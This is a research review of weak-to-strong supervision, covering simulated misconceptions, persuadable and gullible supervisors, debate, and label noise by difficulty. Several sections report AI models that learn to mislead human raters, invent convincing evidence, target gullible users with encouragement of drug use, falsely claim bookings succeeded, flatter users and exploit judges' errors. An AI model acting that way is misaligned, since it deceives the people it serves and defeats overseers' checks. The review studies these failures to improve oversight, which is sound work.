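These experiments are the closest to weak-to-strong training with a consistent misconception, but they match it only loosely. The researchers chose the imbalance and let the errors arise from it, so they didn't control which labels were wrong. In the theorem, the supervisor's errors come from noisy, limited data and fade as it gets more labelled examples, whereas a person can keep a false belief after seeing a great many examples. The practical tests also cover only image classifiers, and an image's background is a much simpler cue than most of the beliefs that mislead people.

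### Can a model simulate a misconception?

A more lifelike supervisor would be given a description of a misconception and work out what it implies for each question. Research on simulated pupils gives some idea of how well language models do this.

*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) introduces MISTAKE, a training method that needs no examples of human errors. A model first invents a wrong answer to a question. It then guesses which misconception would explain that answer, and solves the question again as a pupil with that misconception. If this leads to the same wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27. Suppose the model invents the answer 17 and guesses that the pupil thinks the range is the largest number. A pupil who believed this would answer 17, so the example gets more weight.

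Ross and Andreas ran four rounds of this with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the model on school mathematics questions from the education company Eedi, for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind them. Given a misconception, the model had to choose the matching wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.4%, which is still low, since guessing at random among the wrong answers would get 33%.

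GPT-4.1 did better at making the specified mistake, at 66.3%, but it solved 92.4% of the math questions correctly when asked to. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but a researcher who prompts a model to hold a misconception should still expect a fair number of its labels to reflect something else.

MISTAKE had a larger effect on generating plausible errors. The share of generated answers that matched one of the teachers' wrong options rose from 22.6% to 37.1%. With GPT-4.1, the consistency check alone raised it from 44.7% to 49.0%. Pupils may still give an answer that doesn't match, and the teachers' options are only informed guesses about pupils. Training also slightly improved performance on the reverse task of identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer. The score rose from 0.178 to 0.204, where 1 means always ranking the right misconception first.

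Holding on to a misconception is harder than producing one wrong answer. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven models to play a pupil who had given a wrong answer, and then gave them one of three kinds of feedback. The first addressed the misconception behind the answer. The second addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. A faithful pupil should switch to the correct answer mainly after the first. The team measured this with the Selective Flip Score:

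SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after the targeted, mismatched and generic feedback. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the content of the feedback made no difference. These are results on one of the two datasets, with the basic prompt:

| Model | Targeted | Mismatched | Generic | SFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
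| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either dataset, even when the prompt encouraged it to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models that were best at solving the problems tended to have the lowest scores. They responded to any criticism by solving the problem properly.

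One reason may be that the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. In a further test, the models first had to explain their wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they got feedback. Real pupils don't always meet the ideal either, since they sometimes find the mistake after hearing only that an answer is wrong. The study also covers only mathematics, where a capable model can easily work out the right answer.

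Training helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of pupils who changed their minds only for a good reason. SFS rose by 0.555 on one dataset and 0.250 on the other for Qwen3-4B, and by 0.447 and 0.090 for Llama-3.1-8B.

If an artificial supervisor drops its misconception at the first objection, this matters a great deal when the student can argue back, as in a debate. The student would have an easier job than it would with a stubborn person, so the training method would look better than it is. The weakness hardly matters if the supervisor labels a fixed set of questions and never sees a reply.

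### Labels from people who hold the misconception

No published experiment seems to have trained a strong student on labels containing real human misconceptions and measured how much of the gap the student recovered. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) proposes filtering and reweighting weak labels by their estimated reliability, and lists annotators' bias and expertise as topics for further research.

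The nearest work again comes from education. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) reports that training a model to imitate students' responses made it significantly less truthful on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Adding special markers to the training text restored some of the lost truthfulness. But the goal was to reproduce the students' errors, so the result doesn't show whether a strong model would have corrected them.

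Suitable data are also scarce. School tests usually record only final answers, and Liu and colleagues note that a few misconceptions are common while most are rare. In their experiment with ten misconceptions, models given 80 worked examples of each learned only one reliably. The Eedi collection has 4,338 labelled answers for 2,587 misconceptions, fewer than two each on average. A student model could hardly learn one of these from the labels alone, though it might recognise a common one from its earlier training. A proper test would need many answers from people who share a misconception, and a second set of labels with the same number of errors placed at random.

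## Supervisors that can be persuaded

A supervisor with a misconception about antibiotics gives the same wrong label however the student words its answer, but a persuadable supervisor can change its verdict when the argument is more persuasive. The student can therefore cause additional wrong labels during training.

Suppose a student answers half its questions correctly, and the supervisor approves 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is

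0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The student could raise its approval rate to 0.70 by getting 75% of the questions right. It could also stay at 50% and write its wrong answers so convincingly that the supervisor approves 60% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and on hard questions the second may be much easier to learn. The second change also lowers the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 60%, so the supervisor's accuracy measured before training no longer describes the labels the student gets at the end.

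### People judging an AI's answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people judge a model they know is usually but not always right. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on 75% of them.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. The conversation multiplied their odds on that answer by about 4.5 when it was right, and still more than doubled them when it was wrong. These figures give a rough target for building an artificial supervisor that is about as persuadable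 as these people.

Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made them move less towards the model's answer, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the other group's. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up that GPT-4 had written. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

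After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of 39 participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even if the claim was irrelevant to the conclusion.

That reading is plausible, but some of the effect could have another cause. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones where a web search misleads people who never saw GPT-4's answer. Only ten people did the task without AI help, too few to settle this. They were 73% accurate on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

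The weaknesses of the people in these studies were natural rather than designed, and nobody had trained the models to exploit them. The studies therefore show that people can be moved towards wrong answers, but not what a student learns from their judgements.

### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what a student learns when its reward comes from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from models trained on people's ratings. The second model's reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

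Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
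| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The passage model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests people thought of. Control models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

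In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the passage model could rarely have been right. The software cut each story so short during training that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no story at all, so it had no way to check which answer was correct and could only score how good the argument sounded.

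They repeated the run with chatbot preferences, restoring the full stories and switching to a newer model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

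Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. But their paper doesn't mention this, and it presents the result as a product of standard training. The criticism seriously weakens that claim. The result is still useful as evidence about an extreme case. If the student can't find the right answer and the supervisor can't check it, training can improve little except persuasiveness, and people are fooled. The corrected run suggests that a student may answer honestly when it can find the right answer and the supervisor can recognise it.

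The people in this study were naturally weak supervisors, apart from the effect of the time limit. The reward model was weak at least partly because the study deliberately withheld the story from it. The experiment had no debate condition.

### When only a few supervisors are gullible

Some people are much easier to persuade than others, and a student may be able to tell who they are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. In one setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits such as drug use, and the researchers designed the gullible ones to give better ratings when the model encouraged those habits.

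When every user was gullible, the model started out almost entirely well behaved but learned to encourage the habits within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users were gullible, it still learned to encourage the habits in those users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Descriptions of the gullible users hinted that they depended on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without such hints.

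Having a few gullible users among the supervisors resembles having a misconception confined to one topic. Gullible users give at most 2% of the ratings, so the supervisors' average accuracy could look excellent. But the student can predict which ratings come from them, and it learns a separate rule for those ratings. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this behaviour when only 2% of users were gullible.

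The attempted fixes were unreliable. Ordinary safety data made little difference to the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed, this stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

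Every user in these experiments was a language model, and Williams and colleagues concede that some settings were unrealistic. They also note that paid raters are less exposed to manipulation than ordinary users. The student usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### A reward with a setting for suggestibility

Harris and colleagues used their arithmetic test, which has an adjustable suggestibility s, to try out a method called evaluation-conditioned training. Each training prompt accurately describes the evaluator, including its flaws. After training, developers describe an evaluator without the flaws and hope the student behaves accordingly.

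This is the full reward for checking a user's one-digit addition:

| Student's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are correct" | max(1, s) | s |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

When the user is wrong, the student therefore gains by agreeing only if s is above 1. For example, if a user says that 4 + 3 is 8, the student loses 0.4 by agreeing when s is 0.6 and gains 0.4 when s is 1.4.

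During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage of 1.5, so the crossover at s = 1 was labeled 67%. The final test used a label of 0%, lower than any in training. This extrapolation isn't drastic, because honesty was already the better strategy for every label from 33% to 67%.

A student without the label has no information about s except its average, which is 1, so honesty and agreement have the same expected reward when the user's answer is wrong. Since half the users were wrong, a student that always agreed and one that was always honest would both earn an average of 1.0625 per problem. The reward without labels therefore neither favoured nor discouraged flattery overall. A student that read the label and flattered only when that increased its reward could earn 1.125.

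That fits the results. The table gives means and standard deviations over nine runs with different random seeds, except for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Baseline, no label | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| Accurate labels | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

The false agreement rate seems to be measured as a share of all problems, because for the untrained model it and accuracy add up to 100%. About half the users were wrong, so the untrained model agreed with nearly every wrong user. The model still did this after ordinary training, and after training with labels that didn't match the reward.

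The average for accurate labels obscures a split among the nine runs. Six learned to use the label, and three kept the model's original tendency to agree. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. The method could work very well, but a developer couldn't count on any single run. The team also tested each model with a low suggestibility label every 50 steps to choose which version to keep. That check presumably used correct answers, which wouldn't be available for questions that nobody can answer reliably.

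This is a clean test of the incentive to flatter, but the supervisor can't really be persuaded. The student has only two permitted replies, so it can't invent a better argument, and nothing it writes can raise s. It also starts with a strong habit of flattery instead of learning one from the supervisor. The weakness was engineered, and the experiment didn't involve debate.

### The same method with slanted articles

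The other experiment on evaluation-conditioned training used fixed examples with a political slant. Harris and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses on 60 political and social topics from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The responses from each perspective contained good arguments for its own side and poor ones for the other. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 examples, with or without a description of each example's perspective.

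At test time, they described an unbiased evaluator to the model and gave it 1,350 new pairs of requests, each pair asking for both sides of an issue. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated the two sides alike.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Baseline, no label | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Accurate labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

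Training on slanted text did a lot of damage, and accurate labels prevented a little under half of it. Each average covers five runs with different seeds. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training text, so it may have favoured that model's style, and Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as indicating only the direction of the effects.

The slant was introduced deliberately, but this supervisor couldn't be persuaded either, because the text was fixed before training. The result suggests that describing the source of an error can help with errors other than flattery.

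Whether the method would work with people depends on how well developers can describe human weaknesses. An inaccurate description could teach the student the wrong lesson, and the student might not believe that a flawless evaluator exists. The paper argues that describing how feedback goes wrong should be easier than giving perfect feedback. That seems right when a rater had only three minutes, but it is less obvious when the error comes from a misconception that the developers share.

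### Judges who already have an opinion

Persuasion also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time, an arrangement called consultancy. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The judges really held these beliefs, though the researchers selected people for them.

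The single adviser was persuasive in both directions, but more so when it argued for the right answer. When people began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% ended up right, while 51% ended up wrong when they began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers debated, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after a debate and about 56% after advice. Sceptics improved under both arrangements, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

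Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o judges the participants' demographic details and beliefs. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters had the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The human participants had reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could be good supervisors. For an experiment that needs human-like errors, the higher accuracy is a familiar problem, because models simulating people often use knowledge those people lack.

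*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 507 people and newer models. The claims were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

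Debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser ended at about 50%. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

The AI judges received their beliefs through a system prompt, so their weakness was engineered. These are some of the results for debate:

| Judge | All judges, before → after | Judges given the false belief, before → after |
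| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Hearing both sides made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 judges with the false belief less accurate. They seem to have used the debate to find support for the view in their prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief corrected some of their errors but were still wrong on about 80% of the claims. By contrast, a single adviser raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief from 11% to 21%, but lowered that of judges with the true belief from 92% to 75%.

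The prompt may partly explain this, because it told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they heard strong reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. By contrast, the simulated pupils that Do and colleagues tested dropped their wrong answers after almost any criticism. Prompted beliefs can be too firm or too weak, and either problem can change how useful debate appears.

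Judges can also persuade one another. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after a debate. A judge that was alone in being right gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in being wrong. Adding more copies of a persuadable supervisor may therefore not fix the problem. In panels of different models, a correct minority gave in less often than an incorrect one.

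### Debate before a weaker judge

The argument for debate is that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose, so an opponent protects the judge from being persuaded by one. Two experiments from 2024 tested this with judges that knew less or were less capable than the debaters.

Khan and colleagues weakened the judge by hiding a story that the debaters could read. Debate helped both people and weaker language models, and Rahman and colleagues report that non-expert people reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, however, Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result.

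Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On the tasks with no hidden information, the judges were weaker only because they were less capable models, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also tested a version in which the stronger model chose its own side. Adding an opponent helped the judge when the stronger model had chosen the wrong side but did some harm when it had chosen the right one, so overall accuracy didn't reliably improve.

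Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results among AI judges without assigned beliefs. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. A judge close to the debaters' level has little to learn from them, and a very weak one can't evaluate their arguments. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, since they gained from debate even though their gap with Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest.

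A persuadable supervisor should do the most damage when debaters are trained against it, but most of this work did not train the debaters that way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did. It trained a student model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging the solutions. When the judge's approval was the only reward, the student quickly learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Adding a critic that argued against the student kept the judge accurate throughout training. At its best, the student recovered 45% of the performance gap, and the gain lasted through many further training steps.

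This is the closest test of debate as a way to train a strong student under a weak, exploitable supervisor, and debate clearly helped. However, the judge's errors were incidental, and the subject was mathematics, where a critic can point to a faulty step. The paper also warns that, without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge. A popular misconception would make that easier, because the critic could win by appealing to what the judge already believes, and an honest student would then lose reward for a correct answer.

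## Supervisors that fail on hard questions

Nearly all supervisors make more mistakes on harder questions. A difficulty-dependent error rate is the share of wrong labels at each level of difficulty.

Suppose a supervisor labels 300 yes-or-no questions, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. It gets 5% of the easy questions wrong, 25% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones. Overall, 30% of its labels are wrong, and two thirds of those 90 errors are on hard questions. A supervisor can do worse on hard questions than random guessing, as this one does, when those questions have a tempting wrong answer.

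One possible remedy is to take the majority answer of 11 supervisors. How well this works depends on whether their mistakes are independent or shared.

| Questions | One supervisor wrong | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, same errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5% | almost 0% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 3% | 25% |
| Hard | 60% | 75% | 60% |

If the errors are independent, voting reduces errors on easy and medium questions but increases them on hard ones, because most votes on a hard question are likely to be wrong. If all 11 voters make the same errors, voting changes nothing. The panel is then always unanimous, so disagreement can't be used to find the errors.

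On questions with more than two options, voting can still work if the wrong answers are spread across the options, for the same reason that a network can learn to read digits from mostly wrong labels. Voting fails if one tempting wrong answer gets the most votes.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models by reinforcement learning, counting each model's own most common answer as correct. Only models with extra mathematical pre-training improved. One of the others got better at science questions for a while, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement among its own answers.

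### OpenAI's three measures of difficulty

Another remedy is to leave out the hard questions and hope for easy-to-hard generalization. In the example, this would cut the labels' error rate from 30% to 15%. Burns and colleagues tested the idea in a separate appendix to their 2023 paper. They used only correct labels, so the experiments contain no supervisor errors, natural or injected, and measure only what a student loses by training without hard examples.

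The team measured the difficulty of chess puzzles by their Elo ratings on the website Lichess. Elo is the standard measure of strength in chess, and Lichess rates both people and puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the two. Under the usual formula, someone rated 800 points below a puzzle solves it about 1% of the time. The team trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard.

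Models trained on easy puzzles did well on the test set as a whole. On puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well above those they had trained on, they often beat the same pretrained model without puzzle training. But on puzzles above 2000 they did no better than the pretrained model, and sometimes slightly worse. The pretrained model was a strong baseline because its training data included games by players rated at least 1800. Training on easy puzzles seems to have shifted the models towards play suited to easy puzzles without eliciting more of their pretrained ability on hard positions.

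For language tasks, the team defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided every larger model did too. If four models of increasing size answer a question and only the second gets it wrong, the third model sets the difficulty, because the smallest model's success may have been luck. The team trained students on items up to a chosen difficulty, with the same number of examples each time, and tested them on items of all difficulties.

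Leaving out harder items generally lowered accuracy somewhat, even with perfect labels. Small students were an exception, since their accuracy rose at first but fell once the training items became too hard for them to fit. Large students often did well after training only on easy items.

For the last measure, GPT-4 judged which question in a pair was easier, and the team turned these judgments into Elo ratings. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized very well. But the ratings may have been inaccurate, in which case some hard questions ended up in the "easy" training set and made the result look better than it was. GPT-4 also tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

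### Hard for people and hard for models

Burns and colleagues warn that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how far the two kinds of difficulty differ. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions and applied item response theory, a method that exam boards use. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

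P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Fitting the formula to all the answers gives a difficulty for every question.

These difficulties were only loosely related to human measures of difficulty such as school grade. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics questions and −0.08 in another.

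*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of question difficulty, including grade level, expert ratings and the required cognitive skill. The measures agreed poorly with one another, but on nearly all of them, models were less accurate on harder questions. The two papers are compatible, because average accuracy can fall from one grade to the next even if grade is a poor predictor of how hard any single question is.

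Researchers can build a supervisor that fails on hard questions by putting wrong labels on questions that people find hard. Some of those questions will be easy for the student, so copying the wrong labels will reduce its accuracy more than it would on questions that are also hard for the student.

OpenAI flipped labels on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident. Wrong labels like these, on questions that models find hard, should do less damage. A supervisor that fails on such questions might also fail at simple counting, which few people would. A good result with this supervisor is therefore weak evidence about one that fails where people do, and vice versa. Records of which questions people actually get wrong would be a better basis for testing human oversight than a model's failures or question length.

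Measuring difficulty by a model's own success rate can also make solvable questions look unsolvable. Rahman, Shen and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and dropped questions that the model never solved. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 19% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so some of the dropped questions were probably solvable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines the reliability of such difficulty labels.

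### Clean easy labels or noisy hard ones

People who supervise a stronger model can ask for labels on hard questions and accept many mistakes, or they can label only easy questions and get most of them right. Hase and colleagues compared training on the two kinds of question, at first with correct labels for both. They scored the results by the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

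The three terms are the strong model's accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions, and no questions. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, SGR is 0.8. SGR's lower reference point is the strong model's accuracy before training, so unlike PGR, it involves no weak supervisor.

Llama-2-70b usually had an SGR between 0.7 and 1, often after seeing only ten easy examples in its prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy and hard examples alike draw out knowledge the model already has. When they tested on college science questions, SGR was 0.74 after training on eighth-grade questions and 0.57 after training on third-grade ones.

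Some of these estimates are very uncertain. SGR was 0.96 ± 0.10 on grade-school science, but 0.72 ± 0.93 on a set of trivia questions that require several steps of reasoning. The second range is so wide that easy data could be useless or better than hard data. The pattern across datasets is more convincing than the separate measurements.

The team then deliberately mislabelled some questions, hard ones twice as often as easy ones. They trained a linear classifier on either high-school or college science questions and tested it on college questions. Training on the easier, high-school questions gave better results once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since experts get at least 28% of the questions wrong on one graduate-level science test.

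This is the most direct test of the trade-off, but training on correct labels of mixed difficulty raised the model's accuracy on these questions only from 48% to 53%. The wrong labels were also presumably random within each group. If experts tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers, their errors on hard questions could do more damage than random ones, and the case for training on easy data would be stronger.

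### Tests that favour hard data

Kordi and colleagues were less optimistic about training on easy data. They sorted each set of questions into ten bins by difficulty for models, trained on one bin at a time and tested on the other nine. Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty and less as the gap grew, sometimes lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model. Training only on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

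Kordi and colleagues see this as a direct challenge to Hase and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. SGR compares easy with hard training data, while Kordi and colleagues measure the improvement over a model that can already follow instructions. If hard data would barely help such a model, a small gain from easy data isn't a failure to generalize. Kordi and colleagues' hardest bins may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model will get those wrong. Still, their ten narrow bins separate easy from hard much more sharply than human ratings do, and the decline appeared in models of several sizes from two families.

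In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared training on noisy hard data with training on clean easy data. They took about 42,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and split them into easier subproblems. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct solutions with wrong ones written by language models, and trained Llama-3-8B on the result.

Hard problems led to higher accuracy than subproblems, even when 90% of the final answers to the hard problems were wrong and only 10% of those to the subproblems were. The gap in that case was about 11 percentage points on one test and 17 on another. Adding the subproblems to the hard problems raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

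The reason seems to be that a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. In a sample of wrong solutions by GPT-4o-mini, only 11.7% of the steps were faulty. When the solutions came from a model that got 40% of its steps wrong, the student scored 32.8% on competition problems instead of 44.8%, although about nine in ten final answers were wrong in both cases.

The wrong solutions also came from models more capable than the student. He and colleagues call these models weak teachers because they fail on these problems, but an 8-billion-parameter student can learn a great deal from GPT-4o's mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that a strong student should learn from a weaker supervisor's failed attempts. It also can't apply to supervisors that answer only yes or no, since their labels contain no correct steps.

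Wrong labels did more harm in reinforcement learning, which usually depends on the final answer alone. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems labelled with its own wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9% lower on a standard set of competition problems and 10% lower on the harder AIME exam than with correct labels. Earlier studies had found much smaller losses, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in their dataset were correct.

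Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a collection of database queries and found errors in 62%. Training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is rare evidence about real human errors, although they didn't separate hard questions from easy ones.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues found more tolerance of wrong labels when they replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. A student model that is already good at a subject seems to be less affected by wrong labels, but a student is least likely to be good at the hardest questions.

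*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reward a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces it. A wrong answer the model is likely to produce should therefore do more harm than an absurd one. But absurd labels can also do harm, since accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels.

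### Using easy labels to reach hard questions

Several methods train a model on easy questions and then let it supervise itself or another model on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) assumes human labels are good on easy problems, trains an evaluator on those problems, and uses it to score another model's answers to hard problems. The evaluator must not rely on cues that work only on easy problems. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) trains a model on a small set of labelled easy questions, has it label harder ones, and uses its uncertainty to decide which of those labels to keep.

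*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* applies a similar idea to a weak supervisor with natural errors. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where the answers mostly agree. A stricter filter gave more accurate labels but left easier questions, and beyond a certain strictness the student got worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

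The remedy is to have the student answer the discarded questions after its first round of training. Its consistent answers are added to the training set, and the original strong model is trained again on the combined data. With Llama 3 on grade-school mathematics, PGR rose from 7% to 99% with filtering alone, and to 120% with the second round. A PGR above 100% means that the student beat the model trained on correct labels, so that model's score was not a true upper limit.

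Filtering had helped much less in OpenAI's experiments. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were.

*POPE* (2026) found that progress on hard problems leveled off when easy ones were mixed into reinforcement learning, but continued when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Giving the model guidance on the hard problems avoided the plateau.

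Methods that filter by consistency share the weakness of a majority vote, because a student that gives the same tempting wrong answer every time will pass the filter.

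## Training methods tested against systematic errors

The confidence loss has a similar weakness, because it makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues used it to reach a PGR of nearly 80% on language tasks, where the supervisor's errors were those a small model makes naturally.

This method wasn't the best on every task. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues got better results by training through models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. On chatbot preferences, extra training on the task's text without labels helped the student more. They concluded that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings.

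### The confidence loss on other models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21.

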